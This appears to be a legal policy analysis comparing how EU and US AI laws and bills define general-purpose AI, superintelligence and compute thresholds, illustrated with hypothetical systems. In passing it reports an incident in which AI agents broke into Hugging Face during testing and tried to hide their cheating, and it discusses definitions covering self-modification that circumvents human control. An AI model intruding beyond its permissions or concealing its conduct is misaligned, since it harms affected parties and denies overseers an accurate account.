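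The test is also not binding. The European Commission says it will base enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can therefore update the number without new legislation, and it has said it may use benchmarks in future. However, a court could disagree with a test that developers had relied on.

### The FRONTIER Act's foundation model

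The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a shorter definition. A foundation model is an AI model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" that meets three requirements:

1. Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
2. Its developer designed it for generality of output.
3. People can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

The third requirement resembles Uuk and colleagues' adaptability test but omits their method of measuring adaptability. The second partly restores the maker's intention as a criterion, which the EU had moved away from. The developer of System D might argue that it designed D only for AI research. That argument would probably fail, because doing research involves writing code, planning experiments and explaining results, and a court could treat this as general output. But the developer would have more room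 to argue than under the EU's "capable of" wording.

The bill has no equivalent of the Commission's numerical test for generality, and it has less need of one. Its duties concern frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exact boundary of "foundation model" will matter to only a few companies. In the EU, the basic duties begin once a model counts as general-purpose, so uncertainty about that boundary could affect hundreds of models.

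### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Most other governments have defined the category less carefully. In their August 2026 survey of 101 laws, guidelines and other official documents from twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a related class such as generative AI, in 42 of the documents. Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one definition, and Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none.

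Just over two-thirds of the 52 do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many define generative AI by the kind of content it produces. Such a definition is easy to understand but uses the wrong criterion, because it can include the single-purpose song generator that the Commission excludes.

Binding law also rarely defines the category. Only five of the twenty binding instruments do: the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online-safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, whether a model is covered depends entirely on a written description or the type of content. Only the EU and South Korea also set a capability threshold and let officials designate particular models.

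### Regulating the model, the system or the developer

Schwab and colleagues also sorted the definitions by what they cover. Half cover models, while only four cover systems in the EU Act's sense. The distinction matters because a duty attached to a model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to a system can also fall on a company that builds the model into a product. Many of the other definitions mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology", so it is unclear whether a rule covers training, the finished product or both.

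A rule about models has to define when a modified model counts as a new one, because developers routinely retrain, compress and combine models. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

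For System B, a third of the original computation would be 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the company modifying B cannot find out or estimate how much computation B used, the limit becomes a third of the EU's upper-tier threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is thirty times lower. The same modification could therefore make a company a provider or not, depending on whether B's developer had published how much computation it used.

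A legislature can avoid some of these problems by attaching duties to developers. The FRONTIER Act does this in tiers. Its top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, which includes the company behind B and D. A large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, so the company gains little by arguing about which version is new. But this approach misses capable models from small companies, such as System C, which the EU guidelines would treat as general-purpose.

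### Models that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives reasons to think that risk can begin before customers get access to a system, which a definition based on sale or release could miss. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and the evaluation group METR reported in May 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. A company may also give an internal agent access to its code, computing resources and safety systems that it would never give a customer.

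A law that covered every internal experiment could burden ordinary research and require regulators to supervise unfinished work. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Act is unclear on whether it covers such use, and Pistillo considers the question open.

The difficulty is that Article 2 applies the Act to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", but to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Under Recital 97, the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines accordingly count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

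Pistillo thinks the best argument for wider coverage begins with the system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An AI research agent needs tools, computing resources and permissions, so in practice it is a system. By this argument, the Act would cover D's model even though D has no customers.

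The main obstacles are two exemptions. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". D does research, but for a company that wants to sell the results, so the exemption may not apply. The other covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market. Pistillo reads it as exempting work before internal deployment. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a law that added only "internal use" to its scope might not cover another incident like that one. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is wider and includes risk from a model's development and storage.

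### Systems A and D under three texts

The table applies the three texts to both systems and to an enlarged version of A, which uses a thousand times the computation but still only transcribes speech.

| System | EU AI Act | S.2938 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Not covered: too narrow | Not covered: too little computation | Not covered: too narrow and too little computation |
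| Enlarged A, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered: too narrow | Covered | Not covered: too narrow |
| D, used only inside the company | Unsettled | Covered, but never "deployed" | Covered |

The U.S. Senate bill S.2938 has no test of generality. It classes any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as "advanced", so a transcription model enlarged past that threshold would qualify. This rule is very easy to apply, but a weather model trained above the threshold would have to enter the same testing programme as a general-purpose agent.

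Whether a law covers System D can depend on how it defines "deploy". S.2938 counts only access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment does not cover D. Its separate duty to take part in testing, however, can begin when the developer takes steps to start a training run. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" similarly requires making a model available to a third party. But a foundation model under that bill need only be "made available or used" in commerce, and the developer's safety framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The bill therefore covers D once the company starts using it, assuming that courts treat a company's own use as use in commerce.

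Whether the EU's Act applies to D may depend on how the company made it. If B is on sale in the EU and the company produced D by training B further, the two would count as the same model under the Commission's guidelines, and the company's duties for B would extend to D. If the company trained D from scratch, it could argue that D had never been placed on the market. It could also keep D and its output out of the EU, since the Act covers foreign systems only if they or their output are used there. A drafter who wanted the same result however D was made could define the covered model as one that a company makes available or uses, and write a separate exemption for research.

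## Defining human-level and superhuman AI in a statute

A legislature can single out the most capable general-purpose systems by comparing them with people. Two bills in Congress define artificial superintelligence this way: S.2938, from Hawley and Blumenthal, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas. Small differences in wording between the two definitions determine whether they cover models that companies already sell.

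### What the words mean outside a statute

The White House uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, not only AI that exceeds people. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". On 29 September an executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which includes System A, although it only transcribes speech. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

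A statute can avoid this confusion by defining the term itself, because courts then follow the statute's definition instead of the ordinary meaning. The order still makes the term an awkward choice for a new law. Schuett recommends that definitions follow people's normal use of language, and federal memos could now use "Super Intelligence" to refer to software as simple as a spam filter.

The meaning of "AGI" varies less, but the differences matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The 2047 date in the survey by Grace and colleagues was for machines that outperform people at every task. The same survey gave a date 69 years later, 2116, for the full automation of labour, which according to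 Sarma and colleagues also requires businesses to put the machines to use.

A loosely defined term does little harm when nobody's liability depends on it. For example, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) lists a bill that would have the Defense Secretary set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Such a committee can decide what the term covers as it works.

### How the two bills define superintelligence

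Under S.2938, AI counts as superintelligence if it has all of three traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

1. It can enable software to work effectively on its own, "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", towards broad objectives.
2. It can enable software to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "most domains or tasks".
3. It can enable software to potentially modify or enhance its own functions, without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

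In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary dated 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed defining artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

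The bill's wording had changed by the time it was unveiled on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's definition covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that the bill uses the word "exceeds" and adds "destruction".

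| Element | S.2938 | Ban Act, 3 September summary | Ban Act, 23 September bill as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the conditions combine | All three | Either of two | Either of two |
| Comparison with people | Match or exceed | Match or exceed | Exceed |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Long autonomous operation | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
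| Potential to modify itself | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Ability to disempower humanity | No separate test | Enough on its own | Enough on its own, as is ability to destroy humanity |
| What the definition controls | Studies and plans | A permanent ban | A permanent ban |

The bottom row explains some of the differences. In S.2938, the fines and the duty to take part in testing depend on training computation. Its definition of superintelligence determines only what the Energy Department studies and when it prepares options such as nationalisation. If that definition were too broad, officials would write some unnecessary reports. In the Ban Act, the definition determines whether building a system is a crime.

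### "All" or "any"

A definition that requires all of its listed traits excludes any system that lacks one of them. A model could outperform every human specialist but only answer questions, one at a time. It might fail the autonomy requirement of S.2938, but it would clearly meet the Ban Act's first condition. A specialised system that could design and release a lethal virus might fall outside S.2938 because it could do little else. The Ban Act's second condition could cover that system, which is a good reason to include it.

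The sponsors' explanations of the ban fit the "all" structure better, because they describe a system that is both very capable and beyond control. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar called for a ban on "AI systems too powerful to control". Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But the Ban Act's first condition concerns only capability, so it would cover a system that its operators could switch off at any time.

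The definition in S.2938 is easier to meet than its three requirements suggest. The self-modification requirement calls only for a potential capacity that could plausibly get around human control, so almost any capable agent with access to its own code might qualify. A court could read the requirement's closing words, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", as describing what self-modifying AI does or as a further requirement that someone has to prove.

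S.2938 also may not cover the kind of self-improvement that worries people most. If System D, which does AI research, designs and trains a separate, stronger model, it has arguably not modified "its own functions". Adding "or to develop a more capable successor" would cover this case.

The Ban Act deals with self-modification outside its definition, and accounts of that provision differ. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary treats that last ability as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a ban on every system able to deceive people would cover existing models, however the bill defined "superintelligence". Axios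 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack.

### "Most" or "a broad range"

A model that matches people on 40 of 100 tasks plausibly matches them on a broad range of tasks, but not on most. "Most" sets a higher and seemingly more exact bar of more than half, but applying it requires a complete list of tasks, and O*NET's long and short lists could give different answers. "A broad range" requires no list and sets no minimum.

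The phrase "domains or tasks" also leaves a choice between counting domains and counting tasks, and neither bill explains which count should prevail. A model might match people on most of the tasks in a list because the list contains thousands of office tasks and few others, but fall well short if domains are counted instead.

Both bills also leave unclear which humans a system should be compared with. System B may draft a contract better than a typical adult, about as well as a junior lawyer, and worse than a specialist in shipping law. If the comparison is with a typical adult, B probably matches human performance in most written tasks, because most adults have no training in most subjects. If it is with a specialist in each field, B may match human performance in only a few tasks. A drafter could fix this in one line, for example by specifying "a professional with at least five years'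 experience in the task". The choice of comparison group probably affects more systems than the choice between "most" and "a broad range".

### "Match" or "exceed"

The 3 September wording would have banned AGI as superintelligence, because a system only had to match people to qualify. The later wording does not cover a system that matches people in every respect without exceeding them in any, but real systems are rarely so uniform. Computers already exceed people in speed and recall, so a model that only matched a lawyer's judgement could still draft a hundred contracts while the lawyer drafted one. A court would have to decide whether "performance" includes speed and cost.

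On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reports. If he meant that Astra matched people across most cognitive tasks, then by his description it would have fallen within the ban as summarised that day. Under the bill unveiled on 23 September, matching people would no longer be enough for a model to fall within the ban.

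But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If Brockman had that definition in mind, Astra would also come close to meeting the later wording, because it would outperform people at much of their paid work. It would also have two of the three traits in S.2938, and only self-modification would remain in dispute.

The remark is weak evidence about Astra itself. Executives have commercial reasons to describe a new model generously, and the word "could" makes the claim a weak one. Once a ban was in force, companies would probably stop making such remarks, because prosecutors might quote them in court.

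Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (November 2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong against the wording "match or exceed" across "a broad range", which many current models could meet. It is weaker against the later definition, unless the precursor characteristics alone are enough for a ban.

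### "Can easily be modified"

A company might try to avoid a capability definition by selling a model with some of its abilities switched off. S.2938 and the 3 September summary both guard against this by including AI that people could easily modify to meet the definition. Stan and Cappelletti do not mention this wording when they describe the bill's definition, so the definition may no longer include it.

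How much the phrase adds depends on what counts as easy, and for whom. A programmer might be able to give B a web browser and a loop that lets it keep working in an afternoon, and this could supply the autonomy that a chat product lacks. B's developer could fairly easily remove its trained refusals, and so could anyone else if the company had published the weights.

Turning B into D would be much harder. If the company made D by training B further, it used another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the hundred thousand chips in the earlier example about 58 days. Few organisations could do this, but B's developer could with equipment it already owns. Without some limit, every large model might count as superintelligence under the phrase as soon as its developer knew how to build a better one. A drafter could set the limit in money or computation, for example at one percent of the original training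 computation, which for B would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Systems B, C and D under the definitions

Suppose AI system B matches a typical adult on most written tasks but falls short of specialists in many fields. Suppose system D clearly outperforms specialists at AI research, but nobody has tested it thoroughly in other fields.

| System | S.2938 | Ban Act, 3 September summary | Ban Act, 23 September bill as reported |
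|---|---|---|---|
| B | Arguable; self-modification is the weakest point | Probably superintelligence | Probably not |
| C | Arguable, for the same reasons | Probably superintelligence | Probably not |
| D | Probably superintelligence | Superintelligence | Unsettled until someone tests it in more fields |

C gets the same answers as B because these definitions ignore training computation. This is their main advantage, since a computation threshold would miss C. But it also means that, under the 3 September definition, C's developer could have continued its work lawfully under the Ban Act's pause while breaking the permanent ban. Stan reports that the Act would pause work on advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and C used only 6 × 10²⁴.

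The disempowerment condition could also cover D, but it is very hard to test. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system could overthrow a government. Evaluators can measure separate abilities, such as breaking into networks or persuading people, and estimate what a system could do by combining them, but two competent teams might reach opposite conclusions from the same results. The 3 September wording was even looser, because "undermining" a government might include running a successful disinformation campaign, though a court could decide that this alone does not disempower humanity.

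### Whether generality can be defined precisely

Schuett doubts that any definition of general intelligence can meet the requirements for a legal definition, mainly because he expects any such definition to be highly vague. He suggests that legislators instead define abilities that could lead to AGI. His example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

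That definition is shorter and clearer than either bill's, but it is over-inclusive by his own standard, since a chess program that improves by playing against itself would meet it. S.2938's third trait avoids this by requiring a plausible threat to human control, but that requirement makes it vague again. California's SB 27 goes roughly in the direction Schuett recommends, because it concerns the computing resources developers devote to recursive self-improvement and does not depend on finding that a system is as intelligent as a person.

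A more direct reply to Schuett is to measure generality, as Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors tried to do in 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", according to *AI Safety Newsletter #64* from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. This definition at least specifies which human the AI is compared with.

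They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how people's results on many different mental tests go together. It gives ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
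- speed

Testers adapt human psychological tests to each domain. Each of the ten domains is worth up to 10 points, so a system that reaches the adult standard in all of them scores 100 percent. In the paper, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 58 percent. The models did well in knowledge-heavy domains such as mathematics, but scored close to zero on storing long-term memories because they could not retain what they learned from one conversation to the next.

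### Whether a court or regulator could use the score

The score is more precise than "most domains or tasks", but it measures something different. A model with full marks in six of the ten domains and none in the other four would score 60 percent and match an educated adult in most domains. A model with 9 points out of 10 in every domain would score 90 percent but fall slightly short of the adult standard in all of them. A statute that applied "most domains" literally would cover the first model but not the second. A legislature using the score would have to choose between a minimum total and a minimum number of domains.

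The scale also stops at the human standard, so a system that just equals an educated adult and one that far exceeds every specialist could both score 100 percent. The score might therefore help in applying the Ban Act's 3 September wording, which includes matching people, but it could not show that a system "exceeds" them, as the later version requires.

A short test can reveal a person's wider ability because people who do well on one kind of reasoning problem usually do fairly well on related ones. The uneven results of AI models suggest that this inference is less safe for them. A regulator would also care about the finished product, which may make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, D's agents could keep notes in shared files and carry on a project for months even if the model itself had little long-term memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat reliance on a very large working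 memory as a workaround that hides the missing ability, but how the system remembers may not matter to someone assessing danger.

Published tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that the best models often approach the top score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, so the tests no longer separate them. Test questions also leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test sets, questions that change every month and evaluators from outside the AI companies. A regulator could run such a programme, but a legislature could not keep one current by writing the questions into a statute.

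Courts are worse placed than regulators to run such tests. Schuett objects to using the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, as a legal definition because courts could not conduct it for every case. They could not run a set of tests in ten domains for every case either, but they could hear expert evidence about a regulator's results, as they do with blood-alcohol readings. At present the score seems most useful for deciding which systems a regulator should examine more closely, and it is a poor choice for an element of a criminal offence.

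### Vague definitions and prison sentences

Some lawyers would answer Schuett that statutes are full of imprecise words and courts manage to apply them. He replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, so courts' success with some imprecise terms does not justify every other one, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He concedes that this is partly a matter of legal tradition, because lawyers in common-law countries are more used to definitions that develop through cases.

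American antitrust law is perhaps the best example for the other side. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, which almost any contract does to some extent, and an individual can now go to prison for up to ten years. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the Act's criminal provisions in 1913. But judges have since had more than a century to narrow the Act's meaning, and prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for clear cases such as price-fixing. A superintelligence ban would begin with no such clear cases, and its supporters fear that the first violation could be irreversible.

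In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court applied the rule that people must not have to guess at a law's meaning. An Oklahoma law made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court held that the law violated due process because contractors could not tell which rate applied or how far a locality extended. "Human cognitive performance" seems harder to establish than a local wage rate.

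Courts tolerate less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones because the consequences of imprecision are more severe, as the Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A company that misjudges a civil rule may pay a fine and change its product. The Ban Act's penalties include up to 20 years in prison, which can't be reversed once served. Vague criminal laws also give prosecutors wide discretion, so an administration could charge a company it disliked and leave a friendly rival alone.

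A more recent case, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), suggests which parts of the Ban Act are most open to challenge. The Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough. The Court had no general objection to words such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what somebody actually did. A jury deciding whether a particular model outperforms people could at least look at test results. To decide whether the model could disempower humanity, the jury would have to imagine events that had never happened, which is closer to what the Court rejected.

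Congress could reduce the problem by punishing only people who know that their system meets the definition. The 1982 decision recognised that such a requirement can make a vague law fairer. The requirement would protect an engineer who made an honest mistake, but it might also give companies a reason not to test their models. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though deliberate ignorance is difficult to prove.

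A ban on development is particularly hard to apply because a developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until training is well under way, and some abilities may become apparent only months after release. A company could finish building a forbidden system before anyone had evidence that it was forbidden.

One solution is to make the crime depend on a written order. A regulator would test D, notify the company that D met the statutory definition and order it to stop, and only people who knowingly continued would risk prison. The definition could then stay fairly broad, because the company could challenge the finding before anyone faced a criminal charge. But D would already exist by then, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. Making it an offence to train above a stated amount of computation without permission could apply before training began and would give everyone clear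 warning, although it would not cover C.

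## Choosing the threshold that brings a system under the stricter rules

A law that applies before training needs a threshold that developers can check before training. But a system's dangerous abilities may become apparent only afterwards, and sometimes only after many people have used it. Most drafters therefore choose a quantity that developers can measure early, such as computation or spending, and accept that the threshold will miss some dangerous systems and include some harmless ones.

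### The problem of predicting abilities

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wanted to regulate only models that might seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Some of the practices they proposed, such as a risk assessment before training, would apply before the model existed. A developer would therefore have to know from its plans whether the rules covered the model, but nobody had a rigorous way to predict dangerous abilities from a plan. One option they considered was to use computation as a stand-in for those abilities and cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP.

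A model's abilities are hard to predict because they don't improve evenly. As developers add computation, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly and fairly predictably, but its success at a particular task can jump. Some researchers call these jumps a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success on the whole task rises from about 11 to 60 percent, although a measure of single steps would show much steadier progress.

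Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter; for example, a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. They add that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict the result that matters. Neither side offers a reliable forecast for a model that nobody has trained, so a legislator doesn't need to decide who is right.

Testing the finished model before release may not reveal everything it can do either. Users discovered, for example, that some language models solved more problems when told to reason step by step.

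The paper records disagreement among its authors over the definition. Some preferred to cover projects that aim at new and broad abilities, for example by using more computation than any model already in use, because a regulator could then apply the rule without first judging danger. The paper acknowledges that none of its options is fully satisfactory.

### Training computation

A developer can apply the formula 6 × weights × tokens before training starts. For systems B and C and one real model, it gives these totals:

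| Model | Weights used for each token | Training tokens | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| System C | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.48 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

An earlier example gave C twice as many weights and half as many tokens, which produces the same total. A model like System C is quite realistic. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was one of the strongest openly available models of its time, and its training used about a third of the EU's upper-tier threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion.

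Anderljung and colleagues also favor a computation threshold because it is simple and objective and tends to select companies that can afford to comply. They estimated in 2023 that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone.

The statute still has to specify which training counts toward the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on text, then another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts at problems more likely. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so with a threshold of 10²⁶, the stricter rules apply if the law counts both stages but not if it counts only the first.

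The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts both stages of training toward the threshold. SB 53 does too, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Counting both seems clearly right because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, reinforcement learning has become more important relative to the first stage.

Reinforcement learning also produces many attempts that the developer discards. If the law left these out and they used more than a third of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would fall back below 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes discarded attempts, but a drafter could add a sentence to make that clear.

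The threshold also leaves a gap when a company publishes the weights of a model just below it and somebody else trains that model further. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for the open release of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶, a band of two orders of magnitude would begin at 10²⁴ and include System C.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves. No government has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find out whether a company has disclosed every training run.

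One partial remedy is to also require reports from the companies that own the computers. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required such reports from cloud companies with large clusters, defined partly by a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A regulator could compare the cloud company's report with the developer's, although a developer that owned its data centres would supply both.

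There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set computation limits, and the level at which they would prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. System C would be illegal under the lowest limit, but under the two proposals with the highest limit it would not need a licence or monitoring, because those duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposal with the lowest limit also sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on later training, which would make it hard to turn an existing model into a much stronger one.

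### Computation spent after training

A training threshold doesn't count the computation used to run a finished model. This can matter a great deal, because a model can do more if it reasons for longer before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that works this way, though the ratio will vary from task to task.

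Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. With the computation that trained B, System C could generate 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, sixty times the length of B's training text. C's developer could use that computation to run thousands of copies on a hard problem.

Ansari concludes that thresholds based on training computation are useful for finding models that deserve a closer look but are not enough on their own. Also counting the computation used to run a model would make the total depend on the model's popularity. A harmless chatbot with millions of customers might then cross the threshold while a dangerous model that ran for one week did not.

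### Presumption and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act treats the computation used to train a model as evidence of its capability. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, puts a general-purpose model in the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

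The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. System B's cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day of an 87-day run. But its developer would normally know this from planning the run, so the two weeks would begin before training.

The provider can use the notification to argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the upper-tier duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider gains nothing by making a weak argument to delay them. The presumption puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider, which knows far more about the model than the regulator does.

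The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or indirect signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output
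- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

System C has few weights and was trained with little computation for a leading model, but it nearly matches B on tests. If B is among the most advanced models, the Commission would have a good case for designating C. It could do so even if C had few customers, because the annex does not require a model to meet every criterion.

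The Commission would first have to notice C, and the lower tier helps with that. C was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, so it is presumed to be a general-purpose model, and its provider must keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. American bills with a single threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP give regulators no equivalent source of information about models below it.

Designation by officials has drawbacks for developers. A start-up can calculate in advance whether training its model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't predict whether officials will consider the model equivalent to the best. The decision may also come after release, when anyone may already have copied an open model's weights.

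### Revenue and spending

A developer's revenue gives a reasonable idea of whether it can pay for audits and safety staff, though it is a poor measure of danger. California legislators added a revenue test to SB 53's computation test mainly to spare start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They then raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. Most of the law's duties now apply only to developers that meet both tests.

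The July text of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

| Tier | Has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Yes | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
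| Very large frontier developer | Yes | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

System B's developer is in the top tier, and System C's developer is in no tier. If C's developer trained a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would become a frontier developer, but with $20 million in revenue it would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent. A research company that had spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would also be in the bottom tier, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

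Any rule that requires revenue has this weakness, because revenue usually comes after the product. The drafters could fix it by requiring either amount instead of both. The rule still would not cover supermarkets or banks, since the money tests apply only to companies that have started to train a frontier model. California's AB 1 offers another solution. Its $100 million test is based on annual research spending rather than sales, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

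A money test also needs a rule for groups of companies, or a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates. But its July definition of "affiliate" mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a court might conclude that a directly owned subsidiary doesn't count. Drafters of company law usually write "directly or indirectly" to cover both cases.

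SB 53's money and computation tests both leave out some established companies as well as start-ups. Schwab and colleagues report that outside estimates in July 2026 put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models, below 10²⁶ operations. The California legislature knew it was leaving a gap. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

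### The small-model loophole in SB 27

A large company can also use small models to get around a threshold. California's SB 27 would restrict how much computing power the largest developers devote to AI research and how soon they use new models to automate that research. It would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months.

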